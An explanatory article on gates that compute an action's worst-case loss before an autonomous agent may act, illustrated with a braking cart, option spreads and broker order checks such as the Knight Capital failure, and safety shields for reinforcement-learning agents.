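# Computing an Action's Worst-Case Consequences Before an Autonomous Agent May Take It

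## What it means to bound an action's worst case in advance

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a delivery robot, an autopilot, a trading program, or a language model with access to a company's files. Some operators use a separate component, called a gate, to check each action the agent proposes before it takes effect. The gate calculates a worst-case bound, which is a ceiling on the loss the action could lead to in any outcome allowed by a model of the situation. It then compares the bound with a set limit and allows, replaces or refuses the action.

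An early proposal of this kind, Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994), imagines a "softbot", or software robot, ordered to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has copied to tape. To prevent this, the paper proposes a check inside the planner, the part of the agent that assembles actions into a plan. Before adding an action, the planner compares each of the action's effects with a list of conditions that the agent must never make false, such as "every file is on tape or still on the disk". If a deletion would break that condition, the planner can add a step to archive the file first, or drop the deletion and look for another way. If it finds no safe plan, the agent refuses the order.

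Weld and Etzioni also considered making the agent prove, in a general logic, that each action was harmless, but rejected the idea as computationally intractable. Their narrower check takes little computation, partly because they assumed that the agent knows everything relevant, that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and that every action has one predictable result. Without those assumptions, one action can lead to many outcomes, and a gate has to account for all of them.

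### The test

The names of the parts vary from field to field. LaValle (2020), in *1.1 Planning to Plan*, part of a textbook on planning algorithms, treats "robot", "agent" and "controller" as interchangeable. The parts themselves are much the same everywhere. The state *s* is the present situation as far as the calculation takes account of it: positions and speeds, or cash and open orders. The action *a* is what the agent proposes to do next. The disturbance set *W* holds everything outside the agent's control that the calculation allows to happen, such as wind, price moves or other drivers' choices, and *w* is one particular course of events from that set. The horizon is how far into the future consequences count. The loss *L* is a number for how badly things went over that horizon, and *B* is the most that the operator will accept. Finally there is the fallback *F*, a known behaviour,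 such as braking to a stop, that keeps the system safe if the gate overrules the agent. The gate then applies this rule:

> Allow *a* in *s* only if the maximum of *L*(*s*, *a*, *F*, *w*), over all *w* in *W*, is at most *B*.

The worst case is the largest loss that any course of events in the disturbance set could produce if the agent took the action now and the fallback took over immediately afterwards. If that loss is within the limit, the gate allows the action. Otherwise the gate can refuse outright, but a moving vehicle has to do something, so gates for machines usually substitute another action. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes two common substitutes: the fallback itself, and the action closest to the agent's own that still meets the safety condition. The second makes for smoother motion.

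The formula includes the fallback because the loss has no definite value without it. An action's consequences depend on what the agent does at every later step. Without a fixed fallback, a careful calculation would have to allow for the worst possible choice at each of those steps, and almost no action would pass. Even a cart a kilometre from a wall can hit it if the cart keeps driving. With the fallback fixed, the gate only has to check whether a known behaviour can keep the loss within *B* from the state the action leaves the system in. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that safety belongs to a system together with its controller and is "not defined in absence of a controller". Similarly, *The cost of a feedback plan* (LaValle, 2020) defines worst-case cost for a fixed plan, as the highest cost among all the histories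 that could arise under it.

When an action passes, the agent can carry it out and propose another without having to stop, keeping the fallback in reserve. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, state the requirement for a "safety filter", a common engineering name for such a gate. An action passes only if, for every disturbance in the set, it leads to a situation from which the fallback can still avoid failure, whatever disturbances follow. The fallback's ability to avoid failure is therefore an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and every permitted action preserves it. The guarantee then holds for any agent, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

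### A cart and a wall

A warehouse cart rolls towards a wall at 2 m/s. Its agent makes a decision every half second, and its brakes slow it by at least 1 m/s². The agent proposes to roll on for another half second. The fallback is to brake to a stop. The disturbance set contains every braking strength from 1 m/s² upwards, the loss is the speed at which the cart hits the wall, and *B* is zero.

The cart covers 1 m in half a second. Stopping from speed *v* with braking *b* takes *v*²/(2*b*) metres, which is 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m for the weakest brakes in the set, so the cart needs 3 m of clear floor in total. The gate only has to check the weakest brakes, because stronger ones stop the cart in less distance.

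With 3.5 m ahead, the gate allows the step. The cart rolls to 2.5 m from the wall and could still stop with half a metre to spare. The agent now proposes the same step again, and this time the gate refuses. Another half second would leave 1.5 m for a stop that may take 2 m, and the cart could hit the wall at 1 m/s. The gate brakes instead. (An owner who had fitted a bumper good for impacts at 1 m/s could set *B* there, and the step would pass.)

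*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proved the general version with a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks mathematical proofs. For a robot that does not speed up, the safe distance is *v*²/2*b* + *εv*, where *ε* is the longest time between decisions. For the cart, these two terms are 2 m and 1 m. The paper also covers obstacles that move, up to some top speed. If people may walk towards the cart at 1 m/s, the safe distance becomes 5.5 m, because a walker covers 2.5 m in the 2.5 seconds before the cart stops.

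Now suppose spilled oil reduces the cart's braking to 0.5 m/s². The cart needs 4 m to stop, or 5 m including the step. The gate's calculation still uses 1 m/s², so it allows the step at 3.5 m from the wall. After that step, the cart hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s even if it brakes immediately. The arithmetic was correct, but the guarantee doesn't apply here because it covers only floors on which the brakes deliver at least 1 m/s².

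Borquez and Fisac ran much the same experiment with simulated racing cars. They built a gate for a track with a friction coefficient of 1.05, then cut the friction to 0.6 without updating the gate. A permissive setting, which lets the car come close to its limits before intervening, had no crashes in 60 laps on the original track and 10 crashes on the slippery one. A more conservative setting still finished all 60 laps on the slippery track, but added about one second per lap on the original track. With no gate, the driving policy crashed in 45 of 60 laps on the original track and in every lap on the slippery one. So a gate may still prevent most crashes when its guarantee no longer holds, but how many it prevents has to be measured because it can't be derived from the proof.

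### What a useful bound needs

The cart's 3 m figure depends on a measurable loss, a disturbance set that covers what can actually happen, a finite horizon or a safe resting state, a fallback, and a calculation that finishes in time.

Impact speed is easy to measure. Hobbs and colleagues similarly write safety requirements as quantities that must never fall below zero, such as the distance between two aircraft in formation minus 30 m. Such requirements are easier to get wrong than one might expect. Under what Mitsch and colleagues call passive safety, a collision counts against the robot only if the robot was moving at the time, so a robot that stops where an oncoming vehicle cannot avoid it still meets the requirement. Their stricter "passive friendly" version also requires the robot to leave the other party room to brake.

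The bound must also cover the worst loss at any moment over the whole horizon, not only the loss at the end. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical driving rules that began at Mobileye, includes a formula for the safe distance behind another car. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, noticed that the formula compares only where the two cars end up. A follower with better brakes than the leader can therefore pass the test even if the two would collide while braking, because its calculated stopping point is still behind the leader's.

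Covering reality is the hardest condition to meet, because no set includes every possibility. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, takes the worst case for a following car to be an emergency stop by the car in front. This sensibly leaves out a comet hitting the front car and stopping it instantly, but the bound doesn't cover that case. Sensors raise the same problem. In LaValle's *9.5.3 Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model* (2020), a sonar occasionally misses its echo and reports an infinite distance. If the set includes that error, worst-case reasoning can conclude that the sonar is useless. If the set leaves it out, the "guaranteed" performance is not guaranteed when the error occurs.

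Making the set very large can also make the bound too cautious to be useful. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe following distances for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and got results from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on their assumptions about brakes and road surface. A car that always kept the distance needed on an icy hill would be safe but too cautious to be practical. They propose dividing driving into many narrow sets of conditions, each with its own bound, but then it is uncertain whether the car has recognised the conditions it is in. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, reserve worst-case methods for problems in which the limits on disturbances are known with enough certainty and do not shift unexpectedly, and in which the resulting behaviour is not too cautious to use. These methods face more fundamental objections when nobody can say what belongs in the set.

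The calculation for the cart can end 2.5 seconds after the decision, because the cart is then standing still, and a cart at rest beside a wall stays safe. Without such an endpoint, the total may never be finite. LaValle's worst-case cost of a plan becomes infinite if even one possible history fails to reach the goal. Some systems can't stop, and Hobbs and colleagues list substitutes: a fixed-wing aircraft can fly a safe holding circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. For a drone, *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) uses sitting on the ground at zero speed. In each case, a finite calculation supports a guarantee with no time limit by simulating the fallback for a limited period and checking that nothing goes wrong on the way and that it ends in a condition that can last indefinitely.

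*Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out that the guarantee holds for any fallback, even a poor one, so long as the gate can accurately predict whether it will succeed. A poor fallback restricts the agent more, because the gate must intervene earlier and more often. If a cart's brakes are guaranteed to deliver only 0.5 m/s², the gate must allow 5 m for stopping on every floor, oily or dry. In some states, no fallback helps. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. Because the car has not hit anything yet, a gate that checked only the present state would find nothing wrong.

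The gate must also finish its calculation in time. If the cart's gate needed 0.2 seconds on top of the half second between decisions, the cart would roll another 40 cm, and the safe distance would have to increase from 3 m to 3.4 m. Mitsch and colleagues note that no distance is safe without an upper limit on the delay, since the controller might never run. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, adds that a gate needs fresh estimates of the state, with justified error margins, and a fallback for when its own calculation fails. Designers can save time by computing the safe states beforehand, so that the gate only has to look up the current one. This is often intractable for complicated systems, and the gate then repeatedly simulates the fallback from the current state as the machine moves.

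### Worst case and expected loss

The main alternative to worst-case analysis is averaging. LaValle, in *9.2.2 Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models* (2020), presents the choice between them as a game against nature. A robot with no idea what nature will do can imagine an opponent who sees its action and "spitefully" picks the most harmful reply, and it chooses the action with the smallest worst-case loss. A robot with reliable statistics can instead choose the action with the lowest average loss, and the two rules often select different actions. LaValle illustrates the drawback of the worst-case rule with a friend who offers either 1 euro in cash or a cheque for 1,000 euros that has a small chance of bouncing. The rule selects the 1 euro, however rich and reliable the friend is. This is an objection to using the worst case to choose between actions, whereas a gate only determines which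 actions are allowed. Even a bounced cheque causes no loss, so a gate with any limit of zero or more allows both offers, and the agent can pick the one with the better average. The gate blocks actions that have a good average but a ruinous worst case, and it can do so without information about how likely the ruin is. Methods that bound the probability of a large loss need some information about that probability and give a weaker guarantee.

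## Trades whose largest possible loss is fixed at entry

For some financial trades, the contract sets what the trader will owe at every possible price, so the gate needs no assumption about the market comparable to the cart gate's assumption about brakes. Option spreads are the standard example. A program that trades them can calculate its largest possible loss with a couple of subtractions before it sends the order.

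### Calls and spreads

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares at a set price, the strike, until an expiry date. US share options normally cover 100 shares, so an option quoted at $3.00 costs $300.

Suppose a trader sells a call option on 100 shares they don't own, known as an "uncovered" call, with a strike price of $100. The buyer pays $3 a share, so the trader collects $300 and must deliver the shares at $100 each if the buyer exercises the option. If the share price stays below $100, the buyer has no reason to exercise and the trader keeps the $300. If the price rises to $120, the trader has to buy the shares for $12,000 and deliver them for $10,000, a loss of $1,700 after the $300 is counted. Since a share price has no upper limit, neither does the loss. The Options Clearing Corporation (OCC), the clearing house for US listed options, warns sellers of uncovered calls of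 "potentially unlimited loss".

The trader can cap the loss by spending half of the $300 on another call, with the same expiry but a strike of $105, at $1.50. Above $105, every further dollar that the trader loses on the 100 call comes back on the 105 call. If the share price at expiry is *S*, the loss in dollars is:

> 100 × [max(*S* − 100, 0) − max(*S* − 105, 0) − 1.50]

The two "max" terms cannot differ by more than 5, so the loss cannot exceed (5.00 − 1.50) × 100 = $350. The Options Industry Council's investor guide *Bear Call Spread* likewise gives the maximum loss as the higher strike minus the lower strike, minus the premium received.

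| Share price at expiry | Uncovered 100 call | 100/105 spread |
|---|---|---|
| $95 | gain of $300 | gain of $150 |
| $101.50 | gain of $150 | zero |
| $104 | loss of $100 | loss of $250 |
| $105 | loss of $200 | loss of $350 |
| $120 | loss of $1,700 | loss of $350 |
| $300 | loss of $19,700 | loss of $350 |

Up to $105, the spread does $150 worse than the uncovered call, which is the cost of the protection.

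In the gate's test, the disturbance set is every share price from zero upwards, so nobody has to decide which prices are realistic. The bound is still small enough to be useful. A gate with a limit of $1,000 would let a trading program open two of these spreads, for a worst case of $700, and refuse a third. The gate must treat the two calls as a single order, because if the program sold the 100 call and then failed to buy the 105 call, it would be left with the uncovered position.

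The cap also depends on the seller of the 105 call being able to pay. If the share goes to $300, the trader owes $20,000 on the 100 call and needs $19,500 from that seller, who may be bankrupt by then. The clearing house, OCC, deals with this by standing between the two sides. Open Exam Prep's *Options Account Requirements*, a study guide for brokers' exams, explains that OCC issues every listed US option and guarantees that its terms will be met. Billions of dollars in deposits from OCC's member firms back the guarantee, along with a separate clearing fund to which the members contribute, according to Cboe's *OCC and Investor Protection*, a page from the options exchange. The $350 bound therefore still depends on the clearing house staying solvent, but not on the share price.

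### Why a stop-loss order is not a cap

Many traders limit their losses more cheaply with a stop-loss order, an instruction to the broker to close a position once the price reaches a chosen level. The order determines when the broker starts trying to sell, but not the sale price, which depends on what buyers will pay at that moment. If prices move in small steps, the sale price will be close to the chosen level.

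On 15 January 2015, some stop-loss orders were filled far below their trigger prices. The Swiss National Bank had been keeping the euro above 1.20 Swiss francs, and many traders had bet on the euro with that floor in mind. At 9:30 that morning in London, the bank announced that it would no longer defend the floor. FX Week's *IG under fire from clients with huge negative balances* reports that Jan Nowak, a client of the broker IG, had placed a stop at 1.1950, 50 points below the floor. IG closed his trades at 0.9235 and 0.9217, about 23% below the trigger, and he ended up owing the firm £21,171.

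There were too few buyers near the old floor. Another broker, FXCM, reported that in the first minute it filled about 200 million of orders, about a sixth of the total, at rates between 1.17 and 1.20. Its systems then halted trading with about 1 billion still waiting. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service later quoted FXCM's published account in a ruling.

The ruling concerned a client of Saxo Capital Markets with options on the euro-franc rate. Saxo's system automatically closed the client's positions at 1.1860, less than a minute after the announcement, and confirmed a balance of £41,789. That evening the firm changed the closing rate to 0.9625, which turned the balance into a debt of £739,141. The ombudsman made Saxo restore the original price. Other clients lost in court. FX News Group's *FXCM wins UK suit over Swiss Franc stop loss* reports that a London judge rejected the argument that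 FXCM had a duty to secure a client's stop price. Denmark's Supreme Court sided with Saxo Bank in a stop-loss case, according to Finance Magnates' *Saxo Bank Wins Swiss Franc Case*. IG paid clients £1 million after the ombudsman decided that one of them should have had a better rate, although the firm had followed its own terms, according to FX Markets' *IG Group to pay £1 million over Swiss franc losses*.

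If a court has to establish how much a trader lost, the trader had no bound on the loss beforehand. The brokers had made a similar assumption, that they could close losing positions before clients' deposits ran out. Two of them, Excel Markets in New Zealand and Global Brokers, shut down overnight. Fortune's *Swiss bombshell leaves blood on floor from New York to New Zealand* (2015) reports Excel's director as saying that most clients with franc positions had lost far more than their accounts held, and that the broker bears whatever a client cannot pay.

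### The weekend after expiry

The $350 cap has a gap of its own. The formula gives the loss at expiry, but the trader's obligations can outlast the options.

Suppose the share closes at $104 on the Friday when both options expire. Wealthsimple's *Bear call spread* notes that brokers automatically exercise options that are even one cent "in the money", so the 100 call is exercised. OCC assigns the exercise to a seller, here our trader, who must deliver 100 shares at $100 each. The 105 call expires worthless because the share price is below $105. The trader owns no shares, so the account goes "short", which means it delivers borrowed shares and has to buy replacements later.

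The trader has received $10,000 for the shares and a $150 premium for the spread. At Friday's closing price the replacement shares would cost $10,400, for a loss of $250. But the market is closed until Monday. If a takeover bid over the weekend makes the share open at $120, the replacements would cost $12,000 and the trader would lose $1,850, although the trade's stated maximum loss was $350. At an opening price of $150 the loss would be $4,850, and without the 105 call it has no upper limit.

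Often the trader doesn't know about the short position. The Options Industry Council warns that investors cannot be sure whether they have been assigned until the Monday after expiry, and that the danger is greatest when the share closes near the lower strike. A trader who buys 100 shares on Friday to cover an expected assignment may learn on Monday that they were not assigned and now own shares that fell over the weekend. Assignment is also possible when the share closes just below $100. The stock market closes at 4 p.m. Eastern time, but option holders can send exercise instructions until 5:30 p.m., according to Open Exam Prep, so news in between can make the call worth exercising.

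With the stock at $104, the trader can restore the cap by telling the broker to exercise the 105 call anyway. The trader then pays $10,500 for shares worth $10,400, but those shares cover the assignment and fix the total loss at exactly $350. This works only if the assignment does come. It is simpler to close both options before the market shuts on Friday, as the broker E*TRADE advises on a page licensed from the Options Industry Council. The result then depends on the prices other traders will accept, so it is less exact than the formula, but no position stays open over the weekend.

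A gate for a trading program therefore has to include the exit in its calculation. Unlike the stopped cart, an expired spread isn't always safe to leave alone. Holding to expiry is a poor fallback for a program with a $350 limit, so a gate that approves the trade should also make sure the program closes it by Friday afternoon.

### When the price went below zero

Other loss formulas assume that the price can't fall below zero. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell at the strike price, so its seller loses when the price falls. For a put on a share, OCC gives the seller's worst case as the difference between the strike price and zero. This works for shares because shareholders can lose their whole investment but don't have to pay anyone to take the shares away. Oil has to be stored, so its owner may have to pay someone to take it, and its price can fall below zero.

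A futures contract commits its buyer to buy a commodity at an agreed price on a later date. The main US oil future covers 1,000 barrels, delivered at Cushing, Oklahoma. In April 2020 the pandemic had cut demand for oil, and Cushing's storage tanks were nearly full. Anyone still holding the May contract when it expired on 21 April would have to accept the oil and find somewhere to store it. The May contract opened the 20 April session at $17.73 a barrel, fell below zero for the first time in the contract's 37-year history, dropped as low as −$40.32 and settled at −$37.63, according to *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020), a staff report from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator.

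A buyer at the opening price who assumed the price could not fall below zero would have calculated a maximum loss of $17,730 per contract, but the loss at settlement was $55,360 per contract.

Pricing software also assumed that prices could not fall below zero. The standard models for valuing options, of the Black-Scholes type, take the logarithm of the price. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so these models can't value an option on something with a negative price. Twelve days before the crash, the exchange group CME told its members that it would give them one day's notice to switch to the Bachelier model, which doesn't use logarithms. Negative prices had already occurred in 2019 for natural gas in Texas and electricity in Europe, according to the staff report.

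The CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021) describes an order check that became more permissive as the danger grew. Interactive Brokers checked every order before accepting it, and normally refused customers who lacked enough spare money to cover a required deposit, or margin. For one type of oil future, the system required the firm's usual margin or the contract's full value, whichever was less, which makes sense if a buyer can never lose more than the full value. The usual margin on the day in question was $8,462.50. At $2 a barrel, a 1,000-barrel contract is worth $2,000, so the system would have required only $2,000, and less as the price kept falling. Customers could open more than three times as many contracts as the usual margin would have allowed.

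Interactive Brokers' fallback also failed. The firm usually sells off a customer's positions automatically when the account no longer covers its margin, but its data system rejected negative prices as errors, so the credit system overvalued the accounts and didn't start selling. Customers who tried to close their positions themselves couldn't enter the orders once the price was below zero. The firm estimated that customers holding two types of oil future lost more than $82.57 million. It compensated them and paid a $1.75 million penalty. CME had published several warnings about negative prices that month, and the firm was already testing a fix but had not installed it by 20 April.

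The gate and the fallback shared an assumption, so a single extraordinary event disabled both. A fallback that reads its prices from the same feed as the gate offers little protection against errors in that feed.

### Checking every order before it reaches the exchange

Limiting the loss on each trade is not enough when a program sends a thousand orders a second. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, gave an example in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule". A faulty algorithm repeats a $6,000 order for 300 shares at $20 each. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders, worth $720 million in total.

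At the time, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the brokers' names without any check. The rule, which ended this practice, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to run automated checks on all orders before they get there and reject any that fail.

The checks a broker must have include controls to stop orders with an implausible price or size, orders that look like duplicates, and orders that would break trading rules, such as orders in a share the customer may not trade. The SEC's example of a typing error is a purchase of 2,000 shares at $2 entered as 2 shares at $2,000. Both versions come to $4,000, so a limit on an order's value would miss the mistake, but comparing the entered price with the current share price would catch it.

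The broker must also compare the running total with a preset limit, which is a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for the broker's own trading. This check is the part of the rule closest to a worst-case calculation. Orders count toward the total from the moment the broker sends them, even if no one has accepted them yet. One commenter wanted brokers to count only completed trades and block further orders once those trades exceeded the limit. The SEC refused because a fast program can build up a huge exposure before the reports of its trades come back.

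The same reasoning applies to a customer who trades in several places. A broker may split a $1 million limit into $200,000 at each of five exchanges. Even if the customer has traded little at four of them, the broker may not raise the limit at the fifth, because in each check it must assume that the customer has used up the limits at the other exchanges. (The same difficulty arises when an AI agent's actions share a budget.) Splitting the limit wastes some of it, but the five checks don't have to communicate, and the total cannot exceed $1 million.

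The SEC did allow one exception: brokers may discount open orders according to how likely they are to go through, provided that they keep checking the model behind the discount. Some trading strategies cancel most of their orders, so counting every order in full would greatly overstate the exposure. The discounted total is an estimate rather than a worst case, closer to an insurer's "probable maximum loss". A firm that expects one order in ten to go through could have $10 million of orders open under a $1 million limit, and a sudden market move might complete all of them.

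Even without discounts, the rule limits exposure, which only sometimes equals the largest possible loss. Someone who buys $1 million of shares can lose at most $1 million, but someone who sells $1 million of borrowed shares can lose more because the share price has no upper limit, which is also why an uncovered call has no maximum loss.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The market access rule already applied to it on 1 August 2012, when it lost more than $460 million after a 45-minute software failure.

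The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Knight's order router, a program that split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. A technician copied new router code to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still had an old function, unused since 2003, and the new code reused the switch that turned it on. The old function had once counted completed shares and stopped when the parent order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting what remained. So when the market opened, the eighth server kept sending child orders for each parent order, even after it had been filled.

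The router turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for 397 million shares. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, an ordinary size, so a check that looked at one child order at a time would probably not have rejected any of them. Together, the trades left Knight owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and short another $3.15 billion.

Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but it didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. A separate price check didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 parent orders. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. At the morning's average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. The firm's main risk monitor showed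 positions only after trades had gone through. It raised no alarms, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy, so it depended on someone watching it who had memorized the limits.

The SEC also found that Knight had no automatic limit on its total exposure, no requirement that a second technician check the installation, and no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the failure, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the old function run there too. A firm with a tested fallback, even a crude one such as cutting the router's connection to the exchanges, could have stopped the orders before diagnosing the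 fault.

Knight's trading also moved the market. In 37 of the stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. A worst-case calculation that assumes the trader can't affect prices would miss this. An option spread's contract caps the loss at expiry no matter who moves the price, but a position in shares has no such protection, and larger positions are more expensive to unwind.

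Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market. The firm fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could send bad orders for different reasons. NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* records that the firm paid $12 million in 2013 to settle the SEC's charges over the August failure.

Adding up exposure across separate systems remains a weak point. In its 2026 findings, *Market Access Rule* from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, still lists firms that rely on several stand-alone controls without considering them together. It also lists firms that lack procedures to ensure that temporarily raised limits return to their earlier values.

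## Shields that block unsafe actions in reinforcement learning

A shield is a gate that blocks an agent's unsafe actions, and researchers have developed shields mainly for reinforcement learning. If a learning robot's designers can write down a safety rule and a model of how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions, a program can work out which actions are safe in each state of the model. The shield's limits therefore come from the rule and the model, whereas a contract fixes the largest loss on an option spread and a broker's staff choose the limits for its order checks.

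In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It repeats this thousands or millions of times, adjusting its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to collect more reward. At the start it has no information about which actions are good, so it has to try them. This is harmless in a video game but dangerous for a physical robot, which will fall down stairs while learning about them.

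A common way to discourage accidents is to subtract reward for each one, but the penalty comes only after the accident and may not prevent the next. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) trained agents with penalties from 0 to 1,000 per violation. Larger penalties improved safety but did not guarantee it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed placing a shield between the agent and its environment, both during and after training, so that the agent tries only safe actions.

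### From a safety rule to a game

The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds at which moments. The letter G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". G(level > 0) therefore requires that a water tank never run dry. A longer formula protects the tank's valve from wear:

> G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

If the valve closes at one step, it must stay closed for the next two. The method handles only rules that, if broken, are broken at a definite moment, such as "the tank never overflows." It cannot handle "someone eventually refills the tank," because someone might still refill the tank however long it has stood empty.

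The designer also supplies an abstract model, which lists everything that could follow each action but leaves out details irrelevant to the rule. A model of the tank needs the water level and the valve setting, but not the price of electricity. The model may include outcomes that never happen in reality, but it must not omit any that can.

A program then combines the rule and the model into a game between the agent and an opponent who controls everything else. On each turn, the agent picks an action and the opponent picks any outcome the model allows. The opponent is the same spiteful one LaValle describes, but this game has no last turn, and the opponent wins if the rule is ever broken.

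To find the states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, the program starts with all states that satisfy the rule at present. It removes every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome outside the set. Those removals may leave other states without a safe action, so the program repeats the step until nothing more drops out. If *K*₀ is the starting set, each round computes:

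> *K*ₙ₊₁ = {*s* in *K*ₙ : for some action *a*, every possible outcome of *a* in *s* is in *K*ₙ}

With finitely many states, the process has to stop. The set it stops at, *K*, is a fixed point, meaning that another round would leave it unchanged:

> *K* = {*s* in *K*₀ : for some action *a*, every possible outcome of *a* in *s* is in *K*}

The empty set also satisfies this equation, so the definition specifies the largest set that does. Researchers call this set the winning region. The shield allows an action only if all of its possible outcomes lie in *K*. Every state in *K* has at least one such action, so an agent that starts in *K* always has a permitted action and never leaves *K*.

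Solving the game finds the fallback actions, whereas the cart's designers had to choose one, braking, before they could calculate anything. The formula needs only *some* safe action at each later step because the shield will still be active to enforce one.

### A tank with four safe levels

Suppose a tank is safe at levels 1 to 4. During each step, an open valve raises the level by 1 or 2, and a closed valve lowers it by 0 or 1, depending on how much water people use.

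| Level | Open valve leads to | Closed valve leads to | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 0 | open only |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 1 | either |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 3 or 2 | closed only |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 4 or 3 | closed only |

Every level has at least one action whose outcomes all stay between 1 and 4, so the first round removes nothing and the winning region is the whole band. A learning agent can take any action at level 2, perhaps choosing one to save energy, but has no choice at the other levels. At level 3 the shield forbids opening the valve because the level might rise to 5, even though it might rise only to 4.

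If the safe band is narrowed to levels 1 to 3 and an open valve can now add anything from 1 to 3 levels, no shield exists. At level 1, opening the valve could raise the tank to 4 and closing it could lower the tank to 0, so the first round removes level 1. Level 2 survives that round because closing the valve leads to 2 or 1. Once level 1 is gone, closing is no longer safe, and opening could overflow the tank, so the second round removes level 2. The third round removes level 3 for the same reason, leaving no states. Either change alone would have left a working shield, which is useful for an engineer to know before building the tank.

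The original example in Alshiekh and colleagues is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres. After any change, the valve must keep its new setting for three seconds. An algorithm solves the resulting 602-state game and produces a shield that forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100.

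Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield always enforces the rule and blocks an action only if the opponent could then force a violation using outcomes in the model. The proof does not cover outcomes outside the model. If a burst pipe drains 5 litres in a second, for example, the game moves to what the paper calls a "paradise state", where the agent has won by definition and the shield no longer has to enforce the rule. The real tank may still run dry, just as the cart could still hit the wall on an oily floor.

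### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. A post-shield works even with a finished agent whose designers never planned for a shield. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can handle a different list of actions at every step.

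When a shield corrects an agent during training, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from the correction. Suppose the agent tries to open the valve at level 4, the shield closes it, and a reward arrives. The designer can penalise the agent for trying to open the valve, which discourages such choices but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid them. Or the designer can credit "open" with the reward that closing earned. The agent then never learns that opening is unsafe at level 4, which does no harm as long as the shield keeps correcting it. Under both schemes, the shield has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield carries out the first safe one, and the agent can learn about the rejected ones in the same step.

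They tested shields in four simulated settings:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. On a 9-by-9 grid it also had to avoid staying on a bomb for more than two steps, and on a 15-by-9 grid it had to avoid another moving robot. The shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds to compute. Only unshielded robots ever had negative rewards, and shielded ones tended to learn faster. On the smaller grid, an unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the best score.
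- **A car driving round a block.** The shield, which took 2 seconds to compute, used only the information about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing when training ended.
- **The Atari game Seaquest.** The shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without rescued divers. It prevented every violation and left the learning performance unchanged.
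- **The hot-water tank.** Agents found an optimal policy with and without the shield, but much sooner with it.

The Seaquest agent was a neural network that received only screen images, and the shield needed no information about how the network worked. But the shield read depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, so the test did not cover errors in measuring them.

An agent that trains under a shield can adapt to it. Brorholt and colleagues tested this in a cruise-control task, where a car must follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. (They call shielding during training "pre-shielding" and shielding added afterwards "post-shielding", which is a different distinction from the one above.) The agent that trained under the shield ended with a score of 6,912 (lower is better), against 11,371 for an agent that received the shield only after training. The second agent had learned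 moves that the shield then blocked. When the shield replaced a blocked move with the best-scoring safe one instead of a random one, that agent's score fell by only 5%.

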